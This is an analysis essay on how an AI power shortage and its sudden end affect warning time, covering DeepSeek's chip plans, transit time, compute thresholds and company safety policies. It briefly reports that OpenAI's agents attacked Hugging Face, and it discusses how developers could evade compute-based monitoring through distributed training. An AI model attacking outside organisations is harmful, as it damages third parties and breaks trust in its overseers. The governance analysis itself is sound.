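DeepSeek lacks the compute to carry out some of its plans. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated in May 2026 that matching OpenAI's best model would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950, according to UDN's *DeepSeek模型訓練押注華為 最快Q4交付新一代晶片*. Huawei could not supply enough of its chips. UDN also reports that DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia chips, which it may have obtained through irregular channels. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* reports that the company was training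 a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion, five times the size of V4-Pro. Huawei was due to deliver new chips between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

Developers also need time to master chips from a new supplier. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese chips worked well for inference but that their makers were struggling with training. That month, a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training takes far less compute than a full run, at least for DeepSeek's V3, where it used 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours.

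DeepSeek reportedly plans to move from using Huawei chips for inference to using them for the full training of V5 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). The claim comes from unnamed industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If Huawei delivers tens of thousands of chips within a few months, V5 could be the first visible case of a leading research team getting much more compute after years of scarcity.

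Even then, V5 would be an imperfect guide to what happens when a power shortage ends. DeepSeek's engineers must adapt their software to unfamiliar hardware, so V5 might not show a rebound that a developer adding more Nvidia chips would get. DeepSeek also trails developers who have already trained larger models, and it can learn from their published work and from seeing which capabilities are possible. In a worldwide power shortage, the leading developer would have nobody to follow, so a fast V5 would be weak evidence that the leader could catch up equally fast.

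## What a shortage and its end do to warning time

A developer that catches up quickly after a shortage leaves other people less time to react, but the shortage gives them extra time beforehand. The net effect on warning time depends on the arrival date, the transit time and notice. The arrival date is when a dangerous capability first exists. The transit time is how long AI systems spend at the levels just below it, when researchers can study a weaker version of the danger. Notice is how far in advance people can see a jump coming from outside signs, such as a half-built substation. A shortage can both delay the arrival date and shorten the transit time.

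### Later arrival and shorter transit

The illustrative developer starts a two-year power cap with an effective compute of 1, and its algorithms improve 3.2-fold during the cap. When new capacity arrives, its running compute rises 16-fold, so its effective compute jumps from 3.2 to 51. Before the shortage, a 16-fold rise took about 13 months. Transit time in the table is the time effective compute takes to rise from a quarter of the dangerous level to that level. The choice of a quarter is arbitrary, and the transit times don't account for the length of training runs.

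| Dangerous level of effective compute | Arrival, no shortage | Arrival, with shortage | Transit, no shortage | Transit, with shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | month 10 | month 24 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 40 | month 18 | month 24 | 7 months | none |
| 100 | month 22 | month 26 | 7 months | 2 months |

The shortage delays arrival in every row, but it lengthens the transit time only for the lowest level. In that row, AI reaches a quarter of the dangerous level in month 11 but doesn't reach the full level until the release, so researchers have over a year to study systems that are nearly dangerous. A capability that needs an effective compute of 13 to 51 has no transit time, because the developer passes both the warning level and the dangerous level on the day of the release.

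Training takes time, so the transit is not instant. If the new run lasts four months and has 16 times the compute of the last one, it will match the previous run's total compute after about eight days and reach four times that total after a month. The developer could test the unfinished model at both points and still have three months to react. But a partly trained model is only a rough guide to the finished one, particularly before post-training, and outsiders would not normally see these tests.

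People disagree about how to weigh a month of delay against a month of transit time. In an essay for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is to have two years of progress spread over two years than no progress followed by a two-year jump. He thinks rapid progress close to very dangerous models is especially bad, because safety researchers achieve more per month when they have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what powerful AI looks like. On that view, the six months of delay gained in the middle row don't make up for the seven months of transit lost.

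### Reasons to expect less warning

Tests on models that a developer releases during the shortage measure what its methods can do with capped compute. In the running example, the best model's time horizon grows from 16 hours to 28 over the two years, on the slower of the two trends used earlier. Extending that growth for another year gives a forecast of about 37 hours. When new capacity arrives, the developer reaches 105 hours as soon as it has trained a full-scale model. On the faster trend, the forecast would be about 70 hours and the actual time horizon 430. Scale-dependent gains would make the forecast even further off.

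The developer may also skip intermediate models. A developer that released a model every four months before the shortage would have released two or three over a 16-fold rise in effective compute, and outside researchers, customers and security teams would have learned from each. If the developer goes straight to its largest training run, these groups encounter all the new abilities at once.

The shortage could also make governments and companies less careful. Two years under the cap bring less than six months of effective compute growth at the old rate, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that AI had stalled. Attention to AI safety seems to follow alarming events. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the new urgency of the company's safety work to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, to evidence that a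 coming model might have critical cyber capabilities, and to rapid progress in its internal research. A shortage might bring fewer such events. But this is a guess about politics, and a government that understood the overhang argument could use the quiet years to prepare.

Two slower effects are less speculative. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. One is dependence: the more an economy relies on AI, the higher the cost of restricting it appears, and businesses would keep adopting existing models during a shortage. Another is distributed training, in which a developer splits a run across many small clusters that regulators do not monitor. A shortage gives developers a reason to improve this technique because it lets them use whatever power is available at each site.

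A rule change or a new transmission line could end the shortage for several developers at once. The few organisations that test frontier models would then have to assess several large jumps in the same months, and no developer would want to be the first to slow down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the new power let rivals catch up, this reason to wait would disappear just as the large jumps arrived.

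### Signs that a release is coming

A gigawatt campus is hard to hide. At Abilene, satellite images showed a second substation nearly complete about ten months before the last phase opened. Utilities hold applications for grid connections, and turbine makers announce large orders. Barnett suggests that countries use satellite imagery, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records to check each other's AI hardware without intrusive inspections. A government could use the same evidence to estimate when a shortage would end and how much compute would start running.

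These signs can mislead, because developers drop many of the projects they announce, finish others late and sometimes pass a site to another company. The two fastest kinds of release give much less notice. A developer can lease a rival's running data centre without building anything, and a regulator can let finished campuses connect within months of changing a rule. In the second case, the idle campuses would be a warning, because satellite images can show buildings that have roofs and cooling equipment but no power.

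Outsiders also learn little about algorithms from watching construction. Epoch AI's estimates of a single site's capacity are typically off by a factor of up to 1.4, or about seven weeks of progress at the pre-shortage rate. Uncertainty about algorithms could matter more, because the developer's effective compute after the release would be 144 if research kept pace during the shortage and 37 if it slowed sharply (β = 2), a difference of more than six months of progress. Outsiders can narrow that range by testing the models the developer releases under the cap, but they cannot measure methods it is holding back or methods whose advantage appears only in larger runs.

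The developer knows far more because its researchers can forecast a large run from a series of small ones, as Tian and colleagues did for mixture-of-experts models. It could therefore have a good estimate of the jump long before the power arrives. Little of this has to become public. Anthropic's policy allows the company to remove technical details of its models and training methods from its published risk reports, although it shares the full reports with at least 200 employees. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but that review may stay private.

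Outsiders cannot easily verify a developer's schedule either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when the run starts. It still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors may therefore get better information about training runs than regulators do.

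The arguments for less warning apply mainly when a large release reaches one developer all at once. If new power arrives in five phases, each worth two to seven weeks of progress, the transit time shrinks much less than in the table, and the shortage could well leave more warning time overall. The pessimistic case is more realistic when a small developer leases a large site, or when a rule change frees several finished campuses in one region. In both cases, outsiders are likely to know more about the coming compute than about what it will produce.

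### Compute thresholds and better algorithms

Governments often use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny, because a developer knows before a run starts how many FLOP it will use. Barnett describes a stricter approach, an international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective.

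Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold in two ways. A developer in a monitored data centre can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows, so regulators must lower it. As the requirement falls further, the same model can also be trained on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If this continued until one consumer graphics card was enough, regulating compute would no longer work.

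Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the start of a two-year shortage, so regulators set the limit at that level. To still block the capability at the end, they would have to lower the limit to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if algorithms improve 3.2-fold over the two years, about 10<sup>26</sup> if they keep tripling each year, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> if they improve 60-fold each year. The highest rates mainly describe catch-up progress, so they matter less for the leading developer.

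A power shortage hides this erosion. The largest training runs stay about the same size, so no developer crosses a new threshold, and the regulator sees no change even as models become more capable. When new capacity arrives, training runs do cross higher thresholds, but their FLOP counts rise only as much as the hardware does. In the running example, the regulator would see a 16-fold rise in FLOP, while effective compute would have risen 51-fold since the start of the shortage.

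Developers can also gain capability after the release without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that letting a model think for longer can change its risks without additional training compute, and that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. A developer with many new chips could use both methods within days or weeks, before any larger run finishes.

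Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would need to restrict some research as well. A power shortage limits compute but leaves research unrestricted. He also finds no clear "points of no return" and recommends acting early, because nobody can say in advance how much algorithmic progress would be too much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify a limit on total training compute, and those limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

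Two of those proposals also cap processing speed, at 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP a second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. With a speed cap, a release would show up as soon as the new chips started running, months before a large training run ended. But a speed cap would also miss algorithmic improvements, and Abilene alone already exceeds the higher cap about tenfold.

### Triggers in current laws and company policies

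Laws still rely on training compute, while the leading developers' own policies mostly do not. The table compares the two. Its sources are *Beyond Training* (2026) for the European and US thresholds, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* for California, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and a 2025 Google DeepMind post updated in April 2026.

| Rule | Main trigger | Status |
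|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute | Revoked |
| California's frontier AI act | A legal compute threshold | In force |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Capabilities, plus a risk report every three to six months | In force since July 2026 |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Capabilities | Being rewritten |
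| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical and "tracked" capability levels | Updated April 2026 |

*Beyond Training* adds that neither the EU nor the US threshold imposes duties based on inference, so a developer that used its new capacity only for longer thinking would trigger neither. The leading developers' largest runs already exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the EU threshold identifies which companies have extra duties but would not distinguish a capped model from one trained after the release.

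An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. In the running example, effective compute rises only 3.2-fold during the shortage, so only the three-month rule would prompt tests. After the release, the fourfold rule would require a test about a month into the first large run. The current policy replaces both rules with capability thresholds and regular reports.

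One of Anthropic's current thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if progress ran at twice the expected rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so twice the rate would be 81-fold growth. The developer in the running example normally achieves 12-fold growth, so doubling its rate would mean 144-fold growth, and it achieves about 420-fold in the year after the release. But the policy excludes acceleration caused by additional compute, and a developer that knew the power was coming would have expected the jump. An ordinary release would therefore not meet this test, however fast capabilities grew. A model able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold.

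OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Its highest category for AI self-improvement includes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A four-month run that delivers 13 months of progress is only about 3.4 times as fast as the old trend, and it happens once. The framework is more useful before the release, because it lets OpenAI test a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework and planned stronger safeguards when it scales up post-training.

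Capability triggers detect algorithmic gains from any source, but only after somebody has built a model and tested it. For example, Anthropic's analysis of a dangerous internal model is due within 30 days of the company concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks, by which time the capability already exists.

In November, OpenAI proposed thresholds that would sit between compute and capability (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They would use perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Perplexity improves with better pre-training methods as well as with more compute, and researchers can forecast it from small runs, so these thresholds could require safeguards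 before a large run begins. However, they would miss much of the capability that reinforcement learning adds after pre-training, and a developer could cross several of them in one run after new capacity releases the overhang.

### Ways to gain warning time and what they cost

Reporting is the easiest response. Each developer could tell a regulator when it expects power at each new building, how large a training run it plans there, and what results it expects from that run based on its small-scale experiments. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers, and suggests audits or permanent inspectors as further steps. Stockpile reports would also reveal unpowered GPUs, which satellites cannot count.

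The main drawback is that rivals could learn about a developer's plans. A regulator would also need staff who could judge a scaling forecast. Developers might submit deliberately low forecasts. The regulator could compare each forecast with the finished model and identify developers whose forecasts were repeatedly too low, but only after their first release. Even honest forecasts can fail at new scales, as the Kaplan rule did. Outside evaluators with access like an employee's could check the experiments behind a forecast while the shortage lasted. Zvi discusses this kind of access, one of Amodei's proposals, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

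A second response is to test models each time a new phase of power capacity opens. Opening dates are public enough that a developer could not quietly postpone the tests, as it could on a schedule it controlled. At Abilene, the phases opened two to five months apart, so tests would happen about as often as Anthropic publishes risk reports. Testers would examine the newest model from a training run in progress and existing models given much more time to think.

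Good tests are the harder part. METR's tasks are already unreliable above 16 hours, and the model in the running example reaches 105 hours after the release. If testers created 50 tasks of that length and timed one skilled person on each, the attempts would take about 5,250 hours, or more than two and a half years of one person's work. Fifty tasks of 430 hours would take almost 11 years. Evaluators would have to do much of this work before the release, and they could use the shortage to do it.

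Developers could also train intermediate models before the largest one. The table is based on the assumptions that training compute increases 16-fold, the full-scale run takes four months, and the developer uses all the same chips for every run. A run with a quarter of the compute therefore takes one month.

| Increase between successive runs | Intermediate models | Additional compute, as a share of the full run | Added delay |
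|---|---|---|---|
| 16× | 0 | none | none |
| 4× | 1 | 25% | 1 month |
| 2.5× | 2 | 55% | 2.2 months |
| 2× | 3 | 88% | 3.5 months |

Training a single intermediate model halves the largest jump in capability, measured in months of earlier progress, and uses a quarter more training compute. It also gives the developer practice for the full-scale run and a model it can sell access to. If the power arrives in phases, the developer can train the intermediate model before the last phase comes online.

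The delay is longer if people need time to study each model. Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before starting each larger run, one intermediate model would add three to four months. Three would add 9 to 13 months, close to the pace before the shortage. A government could create a similar delay with a ceiling on training compute that rises in steps, which Stein-Perlman prefers to one that ends all at once. The government would also have to enforce the ceiling on every developer, and algorithmic progress would weaken it, as it does any compute threshold.

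The last response is to set aside some of the new capacity for testing and safety research. If a developer reserved a fifth of its enlarged fleet, the step would be 12.8-fold instead of 16-fold, and the developer would lose about five weeks of progress at the old rate. The reserve would still have 3.2 times the computing power of its whole fleet during the shortage. For comparison, OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

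The reserve costs more in money. Epoch AI estimates that servers and buildings cost $44 billion per gigawatt, so reserving a fifth of a one-gigawatt phase would keep almost $9 billion of equipment from serving customers or training the next model. The reserve could end once evaluators had finished with the first full-scale model. It would help only if there were enough safety researchers to use it, so developers would have to hire them during the shortage.

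All but the first of these responses slow a developer down, and competitors may not wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and gave the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A common rule would be easier to agree on during a shortage, when nobody could yet run the larger training jobs it would restrict.
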